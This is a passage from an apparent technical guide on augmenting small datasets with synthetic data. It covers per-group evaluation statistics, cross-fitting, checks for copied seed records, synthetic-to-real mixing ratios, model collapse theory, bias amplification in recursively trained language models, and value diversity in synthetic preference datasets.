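Replacing real data with synthetic data does not always do harm. In *Synthetic bone marrow images augment real samples*, researchers replaced real training images with synthetic ones in steps of 10% until no real images were left. They report that the classifiers' performance on real patients remained stable in three tasks, including telling leukaemia patients from healthy donors. The synthetic images still depended on real ones, because the generator had learned from them.

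Testing on real data shows only whether the synthetic data help with the task being tested. A generator could get patients' ages wrong without affecting a program that detects fractures. If the test cases come from the same clinic as the seed, they share its collection bias. Testing on synthetic data is worse, because the trained model and the test can share the generator's mistakes. HumanLM's *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* warns that improvements on synthetic benchmarks may not carry over to real users.

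### Accuracy by group

An overall score of 90% can hide a score of 60% for a small group. If rural patients make up 5% of the test set, a program that is right about 60% of them and 91.6% of everyone else is right 90% of the time:

0.95 × 91.6% + 0.05 × 60% = 90%

Raising the rural figure to 90% would improve the overall score by only 1.5 points. A loss for a small group is just as easy to miss, as in the FastGAN benchmark.

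Measuring a group separately takes enough test cases. For an accuracy of p on n cases, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 20 rural cases and an accuracy of 60%, the margin of error is about 21 points, so the true accuracy could be from about 39% to 81%. A random test set needs 400 patients to include 20 from a group with a 5% share. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes about 92 rural patients, or more than 1,800 patients chosen at random. The formula fails when every answer is right, because it then gives a margin of zero. In that case, the calculation for an audit that finds no errors applies, and it shows that with 20 right answers out of 20, the true error rate could still be up to about 14%.

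Comparing two models on the same cases removes some of the noise, but 20 cases are still very few. Suppose the model trained on the expanded data corrects four of the old model's mistakes on rural patients and makes one new one. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur 38% of the time. The smallest statistically significant improvement would be six corrections and no new mistakes.

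### Group differences in synthetic survey panels

The generated data can also misstate how groups differ, even when the overall results look right. Two studies from 2026 found such errors in panels of simulated survey respondents, but in opposite directions.

In October, the user-research consultancy Nielsen Norman Group reported in *Synthetic Users vs. Human Respondents* that it had asked 604 technology and design professionals, and 120 simulated ones from a commercial platform, to name the field that best describes a certain kind of work. "UX" (user experience) terms were the most common answer in both groups, given by about 70% of people and 84% of simulated respondents.

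Pipeline Mag's *Synthetic Users Match the Headline and Get the Segments Wrong* (2026), an AI-written article about the study, reports that only 44% of real product managers used UX terms, 26 points below the overall human figure, while 93% of simulated ones did, 9 points above the overall simulated figure. The difference between product managers and the overall sample was therefore smaller in the simulated panel and in the opposite direction. The article also reports more than 50 distinct labels from people and about a dozen from the panel, but some of that difference is due to the much larger human sample. The platform sometimes reworded the question and conducted interviews instead of a survey, which may also have affected the answers.

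In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (July 2026), Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that language models can exaggerate the differences between groups. They gave four models the demographic profiles of real respondents to the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, and asked the models to predict the respondents' answers. When asked for the probability of each answer, the models closely matched the overall American results. When asked for a single answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically made the gaps between groups 2.3 times as large as the real ones in the American survey and 2.5 times as large in the world survey. It also identified the wrong group as the most extreme in 50% of the American comparisons and 72% of the world comparisons, although some of those mistakes may matter little because the real groups were nearly tied.

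Chen and colleagues measured the strength of group differences as

η² = variation between groups / total variation

Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. Larger models were no better on this measure. A developer can compare a seed dataset with its expanded version in the same way, but should use samples of equal size, because small samples inflate the share of variation that group membership appears to explain (η²). Among 50 people in seven groups, η² would average 12% even if the groups did not differ.

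Both kinds of error could arise if a model always gives each group's most common answer. If 70% of one group and 90% of another prefer the same term, both figures become 100% and the difference disappears. If 55% of one group and 45% of another agree with a statement, the figures become 100% and 0%, which exaggerates the difference. Neither study tested this explanation, and it cannot be complete, because Chen and colleagues also found exaggerated differences when they asked for probabilities. Neither panel was generated from a seed of real answers, so these errors are introduced bias, not amplification.

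### Testing when real cases are scarce

All these tests require real cases, whose scarcity prompted the augmentation in the first place. Kulynych and colleagues describe this circular dependency. The developer should split the seed into training and test sets before generating anything, and keep all of a patient's records in the same set. If a test patient's record is used to train the generator, included in a prompt or used to set a filter's threshold, information about that patient can reach the training data and inflate the score.

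If a seed dataset includes 20 rural patients, setting aside a fifth of it yields only about four rural patients to test on. Cross-fitting lets the developer test on all 20. The developer divides the seed into five parts, uses four to generate and filter synthetic data and train a model, and tests the model on the fifth. The developer repeats the whole process until each part has been the test set, so every seed record is used to test a model that never learned from it.

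Cross-fitting requires five generators, and it tests the procedure rather than the final dataset, which the developer would build from the whole seed. The five models also share most of their training data, so the usual margin of error may be too small. A pretrained generator may already have been trained on a public seed, in which case splitting the seed does not help.

*Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images* shows how little a small seed can reveal by itself. A model trained on 181 real scans from one centre had an AUC of 0.436 in cross-validation, where 0.5 is guessing, with a 95% interval of 0.251 to 0.639. The paper also reports tests on four external groups of patients, one of which gave a much narrower interval of 0.590 to 0.644.

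If a developer can collect more real cases, it is often best to use them for testing first. Adding 80 rural patients to the 20 in the earlier example would reduce the margin of error from 21 points to about 10. The developer also needs to avoid using the same test cases to choose among many versions of the model. If 20 models are each 60% accurate and their mistakes are unrelated, the best one will score about 80% on 20 cases by luck.

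### Checking for copied seed examples

A generator that copies its seed can score very well on precision, coverage and FID, but it also exposes any private records in the seed. The bone scan researchers compared synthetic scans with the most similar training scans and found no exact replicas. That check is a useful minimum, but it could miss a slightly shifted copy, which could differ from the original in many pixels.

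A stronger test for copying uses held-out data. The developer trains the generator on a random half of the seed, then searches the whole seed for the real record nearest to each synthetic one. If the generator isn't copying, about half of these nearest records should come from the training half. If 80% do, the generator is staying too close to its training examples. With a very small seed, the developer should repeat the test with different halves, because one half may happen to contain more typical records. For text, searching for long runs of words shared with the seed also helps.

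### Acceptance checklist

The developer should set the limits for these steps before seeing any results, and do the steps in this order:

1. Define the population and groups that the model will serve, and set aside real test cases from each. Do not release the model for a group that has none.
2. Search for copied seed examples. Stop if the synthetic data reveal a private record or consist largely of near-copies.
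3. Compare group shares, combinations of attributes and differences between groups with real data. Stop if a required group is missing or an important difference has vanished, reversed or grown without a known reason.
4. Calculate fidelity and diversity scores, and train a classifier to tell real from synthetic. Investigate poor results, but do not treat good ones as grounds for release.
5. Train several models on the real data alone, on the real data with rare cases duplicated, and on the expanded set. Test them all on held-out real data. If the expanded set is no better than duplication, there is little reason to use it.
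6. Report accuracy and its margin of error for every group. Stop if any group does clearly worse than with real data alone, or if the lower end of its interval is below the agreed minimum.
7. Confirm the chosen version once on real cases that played no part in choosing it. If it fails, collect new test cases before trying again, or restrict the model to the groups for which it passed.

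## Mixing synthetic with real data and repeating the process

Once developers have usable synthetic examples, they decide how many to add to the real data and how much weight to give each one. Some then train a new generator on the mixture and repeat the process, so small errors can build up over the repetitions.

### How much to add in one round

Liu and El Emam (2025) studied this problem in tables of patient records. They drew samples ranging from 20 to 50,000 records from 13 large health datasets and trained four kinds of generator on each sample. They then added from a few to about a million synthetic records, trained a prediction model on each mixture, and scored it on real records by AUC.

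Synthetic records helped mainly when the real sample was small or medium-sized. The benefit faded at about 650 real records in a simple table of insurance claims, and at about 3,000 in a more complex table of drug side effects. Adding too many synthetic records could lower the score, and the best number and generator varied by table.

The team also tested seven datasets that were small to begin with. They compared generation with resampling, which enlarges a dataset by drawing copies of its own records at random:

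| Dataset | Real records | Records added | AUC, real only | AUC, resampled | AUC, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer recurrence | 277 | 25 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Breast cancer, Coimbra | 116 | 53 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Colposcopy images | 92 | 2,205 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Colorectal cancer | 700 | 720 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 600 | 11,534 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
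| Hot flashes | 360 | 720 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Lung cancer surgery | 470 | 6,602 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Generation beat resampling on six of the seven datasets, by 0.07 on average across all seven (p = 0.016). That average is probably too high, because the team tried four generators and many amounts of synthetic data for each dataset and reported the combination with the best score. They tried resampling only once per dataset, at the amount that worked best for the winning generator. The colposcopy dataset had only 92 records, split into five parts, so each test on it used about 18 cases and the best of many attempts would score well partly by luck.

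Liu and El Emam attribute the gain to greater diversity. But on the colorectal cancer data, the generated set gave better predictions than the resampled one despite scoring lower on their diversity measure. They did not study whether predictions improved for minority groups.

### Why there is a best amount

*Beyond Real Data* (2025), a theoretical paper, finds that the trained model's error falls and then rises as the share of synthetic data grows. It also relates the best ratio of synthetic to real data to the distance between the two distributions.

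A simple estimate shows where the U shape comes from. As in the earlier example, suppose a seed of 50 records estimates a complication rate of 20% with a typical error of 5.7 percentage points. A pretrained generator can supply unlimited records, but its own rate is wrong by 10 points. If the synthetic records get a weight of a and the real ones 1 − a, then

squared error = (1 − a)² × 5.7² + a² × 10²

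The typical error is 5.7 points with no synthetic data and 4.9 points at the best synthetic weight, 24%. A weight of 50% gives no benefit, and a weight of 100% raises the error to 10 points. With 500 real records, the best weight falls to 3%. This resembles the Ottawa simulations, where synthetic records stopped helping as the real sample grew.

If the generator learned only from the seed data, the best weight for its synthetic records in this kind of estimate is zero. They scatter around the seed's rate, so they add random noise and no information (see "Finding out what the seed data lacks"). A prediction program may still benefit from the smoothing they provide.

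Rules of thumb about the share of synthetic data do not transfer easily to small seeds. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) tested mixtures containing up to 50% synthetic data and found that performance was maintained over one to three rounds when the share was 10% to 20%. For a seed of 50 examples, a 20% share allows only about 12 synthetic ones. A developer who adds 10,000 has a mixture that is 99.5% synthetic. To give the real examples half the weight, each one would have to count 200 times as much as a synthetic one, and a large model might then memorise them. The developer therefore has to choose both the amount of synthetic data and the weight of the real examples by testing on held-out real data.

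### Weighting real data in later rounds

The best weight is easier to calculate when new real data arrive in every round. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) considers a developer who gets n new real examples and m synthetic ones from the previous model each round, but can no longer use older real data, perhaps because a privacy law limits how long companies may keep them.

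Suppose the developer wants to estimate an average. Let σ² be the variance of the data, w the weight on the new real examples, and V_t the expected squared error after round t. Then

V_t = w² × σ²/n + (1 − w)² × (V_{t−1} + σ²/m)

The first term is the sampling error of the new real data. The second contains the previous model's error and the extra noise from drawing a finite synthetic sample. After many rounds V stops changing, and the weight that makes it smallest is

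w* = (√(k² + 4k) − k) / 2

where k = n/m. With equal numbers of real and synthetic examples, w* is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. He and colleagues show that the same formula holds approximately, with large samples, for a broad class of regression models and for estimating a whole distribution.

Simply pooling the examples gives real data a weight of n/(n + m), which is always too low. The errors below are long-run squared errors, relative to using only the newest real batch:

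| Synthetic examples per real one | Best weight on real data | Weight when pooled | Error at best weight | Error when pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 50% | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 27% | 9% | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 1% | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The synthetic data help here because the previous model learned from real batches that the developer no longer has. If the developer kept every real batch, averaging T of them would give an error of σ²/(nT), which keeps falling as T grows, whereas the error with a fixed weight levels off.

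The formula therefore does not justify repeatedly expanding a single seed, where every synthetic sample comes from the same real batch. The method also requires knowing which examples are real, so developers should record each example's origin from the first round.

### How replacement destroys variety

The simplest form of model collapse needs only a bell curve. Suppose a developer fits one to some measurements, draws n new values from the fitted curve, discards the old data, and fits again. The usual fit takes the average of the values as the centre and their average squared distance from that centre as the variance. Because any n values lie slightly closer to their own average than to the centre of the curve that produced them, the fitted variance tends to be too small. The expected shortfall equals the squared error of the average, σ²/n, so

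expected new variance = σ² − σ²/n = σ² × (1 − 1/n)

After g rounds, the expected variance is σ² × (1 − 1/n)^g. With n = 20, it falls by 5% each round, and about 60% remains after ten rounds. If the mean stayed the same, the share of cases more than two original standard deviations from it would fall from about 4.6% to about 1%.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this average shrinkage but does not prevent collapse. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez et al., 2024) proves that the variance still goes to zero. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, so the average across runs stays the same, but only because a few runs with very large variances offset the many that shrink. With n = 20, half of all runs have lost about 40% or more of their variance after ten rounds.

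Groups can disappear in a similar way. If 2 of 20 records are rural and a generator gives each new record the same 10% chance of being rural, there is a 12% chance that the next 20 records include no rural patients. Once the group is gone, later rounds cannot bring it back. The rural share would still average 10% over many runs, because the group grows in some and vanishes in others. Replacement alone therefore reduces variety without consistently favouring the majority. A steady drift against minorities needs another cause, such as a low sampling temperature or a biased filter.

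This calculation overstates the danger of repetition for a developer who generates thousands of samples from a small seed. If the seed has 20 measurements and each later round uses 5,000 synthetic ones, ten rounds remove only about 0.2% of the variance. But because the first fit still depends on 20 measurements, its variance is typically wrong by about 30% and its centre by about 0.22 standard deviations. The ten later rounds typically move the centre by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Comparing the first and tenth rounds would make the process look stable, even though both contain nearly all of the seed's error.

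### The dispute over accumulated data

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues warned of model collapse in an influential Nature paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (July 2024). They reported that training indiscriminately on model output causes irreversible defects and makes the tails of the original distribution disappear. They found this in language models, variational autoencoders and Gaussian mixture models.

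Alemohammad and colleagues compared three kinds of training loop for image generators. In the first, each model learned only from earlier models' images. The generated faces and handwritten digits lost quality and variety within a few generations, and by the tenth generation the digits were illegible. When the researchers biased the generators towards typical images, the images kept their quality but lost variety faster.

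In their second loop, the original real images stayed in the training set, and quality and variety still declined, but more slowly. In the third, every generation also received fresh real data. With enough of it, the models settled at a stable level that did not depend on how good the first model was. A modest amount of synthetic data could improve the result, mainly when each round added few real examples.

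Later work questioned whether degradation has to continue without limit. As He and colleagues recount, Gerstgrasser and others, and then Kazdan and others, studied what happens when developers keep the original data and every synthetic batch. Theoretical work on regression and bell curves showed that the error stays bounded, and language and diffusion models also avoided collapse in experiments.

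The reason is that each new batch is a smaller part of a growing collection. Suppose every batch has n examples and only the first is real. Under replacement, each round adds about σ²/n to the squared error of the average, so the tenth fit has about ten times the error of the first. Under accumulation, the batch in round t makes up only 1/t of the data, so its noise adds σ²/(n × t²). The total can never exceed

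(σ²/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = 1.64 × σ²/n

Accumulation therefore limits the damage to 64% in this example, but the result is still worse than the first fit. Kazdan and others likewise found that the final model did worse than one trained only on real data. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) also shows that accumulation cannot improve performance from round to round. Alemohammad and colleagues let synthetic images accumulate in their experiment with faces and still saw a decline. Their result is consistent with the theory, because a short experiment cannot distinguish an endless decline from one that levels off.

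Dohmatob and others replied with a stricter definition of collapse. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they proved that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) derives a related result for a mixture with a fixed synthetic share p. As the dataset grows, the other sources of error vanish and leave a term of roughly

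p² × (mismatch between the synthetic and real models)²

When synthetic data makes up 0.1% of the mix, p² is one in a million, so this error floor matters only if the real dataset is large enough to make every other error tiny. With 50 real examples and 10,000 synthetic ones, p is close to 1 and nearly all of the mismatch remains.

Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. Gerstgrasser, Kazdan and their co-authors asked whether the error grows without limit, while Dohmatob and others asked whether more data continue to reduce it. Error can stay bounded even when more data no longer reduce it. The floor also depends on the mismatch between synthetic and real data staying fixed. If each round includes fresh real data, the generator may improve and the mismatch may shrink.

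### When fresh real data prevent collapse

In November 2026, Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, gave an exact condition for bell curves. Their developer starts with n real examples, keeps all data, and adds a new batch each round without knowing which examples in it are real. If α_t is the synthetic share of batch t, the fitted curve converges to the true one exactly when

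Σ_t (1 − α_t) × (size of batch t / total data after adding it) = ∞

Each term is one round's fresh real data as a share of the whole collection. If all batches are the same size, the second factor is roughly 1/t. If 1% of every batch is real, the sum is about 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …). This sum grows without limit, so even 1% is enough.

The real share can also shrink towards zero, if it does so slowly enough. A share of about 1/ln t after t rounds meets the condition, but a share of 1/√t does not. After 100 rounds, the first is about 22% and the second is 10%. After 10,000 rounds, they are about 11% and 1%.

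The condition applies to infinitely many rounds, so it is a poor guide to just a few. For example, a constant 1% share of real data meets the condition but a share of 1/√t in round t does not, even though the 1/√t schedule supplies more real data in each of the first 9,999 rounds.

Turgeman and Tirer also limit how much variance is lost on average after any number of rounds. With n initial real examples, the average loss is at most 2/n of the true variance, even if every later example is synthetic. For 20 initial real examples, that is at most 10%, compared with about 40% after ten rounds of replacement with batches of 20. A particular seed of 20 can still give a variance that is wrong by 30%, because the limit applies only to the average over many possible seeds.

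Convergence becomes slower once more than half of each new batch is synthetic. Below that point, the squared error of the average falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the total amount of data, as it would with purely real data. With a fixed synthetic share α above one half, it falls in proportion to

N^(−2(1 − α))

This has a large effect on the amount of data needed to halve the error:

| Synthetic share of each new batch | Growth in total data needed to halve the squared error |
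|---|---|
| Below 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | About 10^15 times |

The error can also rise before it falls. In a simulation that began with 20 real examples and added batches of ten, the error first rose by 25% when the synthetic share was 90%, and by 62% when the share was 99%. After a million examples, at shares of 90% to 95%, training on the mixture was only about as useful as training on a thousandth of its real examples. Developers who label their own synthetic data can exclude it and train on the real examples alone, without needing a detector to tell them apart.

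An experiment with a diffusion model and small photographs partly supported the theory. When every batch contained some real images, the distance between generated and real images (FID) stayed below its starting value, but it improved more slowly at higher synthetic shares. With no new real images, FID never improved but remained bounded. When real images were included but the synthetic share was high, improvement eventually stopped, which the theory does not predict. Turgeman and Tirer suggest that their simple training method or small model may be responsible.

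The share of human data required for language models is still unsettled. *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) derives a minimum rate using a measure of distance suited to probabilities over categories. Its analysis implies a different requirement from an earlier bound, which could become useless when the number of dimensions is very large.

These theories assume that fresh data come from the population the developer wants to model, so their results do not hold if collection bias affects every new batch. Turgeman and Tirer's proofs also assume that the generator samples without favouring typical cases and that nobody filters its output between rounds (see "Filtering samples without removing minorities"). Alemohammad and colleagues found that favouring typical samples reduced the amount of synthetic data a loop could tolerate.

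### Fairness collapse in biographies

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (August 2026) reported in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* that, in experiments with repeatedly trained language models, social bias rose before the usual signs of model collapse appeared. They called this fairness collapse.

The researchers started with 27,752 human-written biographies, divided equally among 28 professions, and trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on them. The model then wrote new biographies in one of two ways. In the seeded method, it continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, so it wrote about half of the text. In the few-shot method, it saw three real biographies from a profession and wrote a new one. The researchers trained the model further on the biographies it had written, discarded them, generated new ones, and repeated the process for five rounds.

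To measure bias, the researchers gave each model real biographies and asked it to choose between the right profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. The opportunity gap for a profession is the difference between the model's accuracy on men's and women's biographies. The overall gap is the square root of the average squared gap across professions, in percentage points. They also tracked scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, on which random guessing would score about 25%.

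As a control, they trained another copy repeatedly on the original human biographies. The table lines up the runs by the number of extra rounds after the first training on human text:

| Extra rounds | Human text: MMLU | Human text: gap | Seeded: MMLU | Seeded: gap | Few-shot: MMLU | Few-shot: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 40.3 | 12.6 | 42.0 | 15.8 | 40.6 | 16.4 |
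| 2 | 38.2 | 11.3 | 39.5 | 15.4 | 38.8 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 36.3 | 12.4 | 35.5 | 15.9 | 29.2 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 34.6 | 12.6 | 33.8 | 20.4 | 26.9 | 13.9 |
| 5 | – | – | 32.1 | 19.4 | 24.6 | 13.5 |

The first extra round fits the claim, since the gap in the seeded run rose by 2.7 points while the MMLU score barely changed. After that, the order is less clear. The seeded gap stayed near 16 through the third round while MMLU fell to 35.5, and the gap rose most only in the fourth round.

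The few-shot run supports the claim even less. Its gap peaked in the second round and then returned almost to its starting point, while its MMLU score fell to the level of guessing and its accuracy at identifying professions fell from 80% to 72%. The gaps within some professions changed much more than the overall gap. The gap for attorneys shrank from 20.5 points to 0.2, while the gap for nurses grew from 9 to 29, with women's biographies identified more accurately.

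Proskurina and colleagues also cite falling perplexity as a sign that the models were still improving. It fell from 16.1 to 10.6 in the seeded run and to 11.3 in the few-shot run. But they measured it on each round's own training data, so the drop may mean only that the synthetic biographies had become more predictable. Measuring perplexity on held-out human biographies would have tested whether the models were getting better or worse at predicting human text.

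The control is better evidence of amplification than the timing is. In the control, MMLU fell by 7.6 points after four extra rounds on human text. It fell only slightly more in the seeded run, so repeated training on a narrow kind of text probably caused much of the decline in that run. But the opportunity gap stayed between 11.3 and 13.2 in the control and was higher after every round of synthetic training.

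A second set of experiments reduced the problem of cumulative training by starting each run again from an earlier model, though the latest model still wrote the biographies. MMLU ended at 39.1 in the seeded version and 37.3 in the few-shot version, much higher than with continuous training. Between the first and fifth rounds, the gap rose from 17.5 to 17.9 in the seeded version and from 16.4 to 18.9 in the few-shot version. These results support the claim that bias can rise while general ability changes little. In the seeded version, however, almost all of the increase came in the first round, so repetition may matter less than the first use of synthetic text.

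Differences of two or three points are still uncertain because the gap varied by more than that between rounds. In the restarted seeded runs, the overall gap fell from 17.4 to 14.2 and then rose to 18.3 in consecutive rounds. For fashion models, the gap changed from 46 points in favour of men to 12 in favour of women in a single round. Other bias tests also disagreed in the continuous seeded run, where one score doubled from 0.51 to 1.02 while the model's preference for stereotyped sentences ended slightly lower than it began. All the experiments used one small model and one set of biographies.

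### An earlier study of political bias

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) had already found in *Bias Amplification* that bias and text quality can change separately. They trained GPT-2, a small, older language model, on 1,518 American news articles split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then generated continuations of passages from these articles, and each later model was trained only on the previous model's output. They used a classifier to measure the political leaning of the generated text.

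Before any of this training, 46.8% of GPT-2's articles leaned right. The share rose to 53.7% after training on the balanced real articles and peaked at 67.6% in the sixth synthetic round. Since the seed was balanced, the bias came from elsewhere, probably GPT-2's prior, and it grew as the process continued.

Keeping a random 10% of the real articles in every round lowered the right-leaning share to 41.9% by the tenth round, and accumulating all earlier data lowered it to 42.7%. Both methods also prevented the collapse in text quality, but neither brought the right-leaning share back to the original third. Training longer so that the model fit its data more closely reduced the bias only in early rounds and made the text worse.

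In another experiment, the seed contained only centrist articles. The centrist share of the output rose from 72.9% to 88.2% over ten rounds, and keeping real articles did not prevent the rise. Wang and colleagues call this bias amplification, but by the definitions used here it was incomplete inheritance, because the output moved towards the seed's 100% centrist share without reaching it.

The classifier scored 0.92 out of 1 on human-written news, but its labels for the later synthetic articles are less reliable because those articles were repetitive and often incoherent. The researchers also used deterministic generation, which always gives the same continuation for a prompt. This may have strengthened the drift by removing random variation that might have preserved less common views. As in the biography experiments, perplexity improved while the text got worse, in this case because repetition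 is easy to predict.

Wang and colleagues also looked inside the model for separate causes of the changes in bias and quality. Weight changes in 3,243 of its 9,216 neurons were correlated with changes in bias, and weight changes in 1,033 were correlated with changes in quality. The two groups shared 389 neurons, close to the 364 expected if they were unrelated. This is consistent with separate mechanisms, but correlations cannot show that those neurons caused either change.

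The effect of mixing in real data depends on its make-up. In the two experiments with retained articles, balanced articles moved the output back towards balance, while centrist ones reinforced the centrist skew. Developers who plan to reuse a seed in every round can correct known imbalances first, for example by giving under-represented groups more weight. Wang and colleagues warn that such reweighting adds its own sampling error, which is worst when a group has only a few real examples.

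## Expanding a small set of human preference judgements

A preference record consists of a prompt, a set of candidate responses, and a verdict on which response is better. A developer with a few hundred human verdicts can use a language model to generate more of any of these. Synthetic prompts can leave out subjects, responses can leave out options, and verdicts can replace people's preferences with the model's.

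### Prompts that avoid difficult subjects

People can express preferences only about the subjects that the prompts raise. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta built Community Alignment, a public preference dataset. The researchers had a Llama model write some of the prompts and told it to avoid politics, health, misinformation and human rights, among other subjects. There may be good reasons for avoiding these subjects, but doing so excludes many of the questions on which people's values differ most.

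Some of the model's prompts were also too generic, so the team had it add details, such as a luxury hair salon chain in place of "a company". Annotators wrote other prompts about things that mattered to them. These can restore subjects that the model left out.

### What a comparison can reveal

Reward models and direct preference optimisation usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(y) is the reward for response y, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

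P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. Only the difference matters, so anything that both responses share has no effect.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. Let s(y) be 1 if a response mentions faith and 0 if it does not, let b be the value people place on that, and let u(y) stand for everything else about the response. Then

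r(A) − r(B) = u(A) − u(B) + b × (s(A) − s(B))

If no candidate set contains a response that mentions faith, s(A) − s(B) is always zero, so every value of b fits the data equally well. Religious readers still have to choose one of the secular answers, and their choice enters the dataset as a preference for that answer's wording or length.

### The Community Alignment survey

Zhang, Milli and colleagues compared what people want from a chatbot with what chatbots offer. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with a wedding toast, and chose one of four answers to each.

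Three of the four answers to each prompt differed in the values they expressed, and the fourth was what Llama-3.3-70B wrote by default. For most prompts, the three answers varied along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One dimension runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and respect for authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy. For these prompts, one answer came from each end of the dimension and the third was balanced.

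The researchers scored each choice as 1 for secular-rational or self-expression, 0.5 for balanced, and 0 for traditional or survival, then averaged each person's scores. They also had 21 language models answer the same prompts, and GPT-4o judged each answer by comparing it with the balanced one. GPT-4o judged 80% to 91% of the survey's own labelled answers correctly, depending on the language and the dimension.

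People in every country differed widely, while nearly all the models' English answers leaned secular-rational and self-expressive. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions. The other 59% leaned further towards traditional values, survival values or both than any of the models.

The human scores leave out every choice of the default Llama answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time and Indians 35%, so the 41% does not mean that most people dislike what the models usually write. The default answer's popularity is hard to interpret because it often gave people a second secular or self-expressive option. When the researchers included those choices, scores shifted towards self-expression, but many people in every country still leaned the other way.

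The exclusion also left few choices per person. If the two dimensions were equally common, each person saw about seven prompts per dimension, so a score depends on about three choices in the United States and five in India. Someone who picked at random among the other three answers would typically score about 0.2 away from the midpoint. Part of the spread between people is therefore noise, and the 41% is approximate.

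### How often a candidate set includes an option

A second measurement does not depend on the human scores. The researchers drew four answers from the same model, as developers often do when they collect preference data, and checked whether any of them expressed a given value. They then asked for four answers in a single request, with an instruction to represent diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The averages across models were:

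| How the model produced four answers | Sets with a traditional answer | Sets with a survival answer |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate samples | 15% | 30% |
| One request for diverse answers | 60% | 53% |

If each separate sample has a probability q of being traditional, the chance that at least one of four is traditional is 1 − (1 − q)^4. Setting this to 15% gives a q of about 4%. Reaching 60% with separate samples would then take 23 answers per prompt. More would be needed if some prompts almost never produce a traditional answer, because extra samples for those prompts would be wasted. Raising the temperature did not reliably help. This kind of repetition is also common in other tasks (see "Getting varied rather than repetitive samples").

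In a small dataset of 200 human verdicts, each on a separately sampled set, about 30 verdicts would come from sets that included a traditional answer. With the diverse request, about 120 would.

Language also affected the answers. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, but less strongly, and some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi. Writing candidates in several languages and translating them might therefore add variety, but the researchers did not test this.

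### Effects on four alignment methods

To see what models learn from such sets, Zhang, Milli and colleagues took prompts from the PRISM dataset and prepared three sets of responses. The first came from separate samples from one Llama model, the second from the 21 models in the original dataset, and the third from asking the Llama model for four diverse answers at once. GPT-4o then chose the response in each set that best expressed a given value, in place of a person who holds that value.

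They tried four methods of teaching a model these preferences. Prompt steering puts ten preferred answers in the prompt, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the preferred answers. The other two start from the fine-tuned model and apply either direct preference optimisation or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. GPT-4o compared each resulting model with the original. These are the win rates for Llama 3.1 8B when the target was traditional values, where 50% means no change:

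| Method | One model, separate samples | 21 models | One model, diverse request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt steering | 49.0% | 51.1% | 52.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.5% | 56.3% | 69.6% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| GRPO | 51.2% | 58.3% | 82.7% |

No method worked with separate samples from one model. Using responses from 21 models helped a little, and asking one model for diverse answers in a single request helped much more. Most other combinations of value and method showed a similar pattern, but survival values produced some exceptions. The models fine-tuned towards those values reached 60% to 65% even with responses from the 21 models. Prompt steering of the 8B model towards survival values did worse with the diverse answers, winning 42.8% of comparisons, compared with 49.4% with answers from the 21 models.

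GPT-4o both chose the preferred responses and scored the trained models. On 120 hand-labelled pairs, it was right 85.8% of the time about traditional values and 78.3% about survival values. Using the same judge throughout makes the three datasets comparable, but a model could also score well by learning the judge's mistakes. Nobody with traditional or survival values judged the results.

The two dimensions also cover only part of what people disagree about. This matters less for the negative result, since a dataset that misses such broad differences probably misses narrower ones too. Zhang, Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the positive result is weaker because they did not show that the diverse request helps with other kinds of preference. An answer that a model generates as traditional may also be a stereotype that people with traditional values would not choose.

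The finished dataset has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. It still has collection bias. All annotators needed some English, even in Brazil and Italy, and 69% of those in India were men. The researchers offer smaller subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance them by education.

### When models exaggerate human preferences

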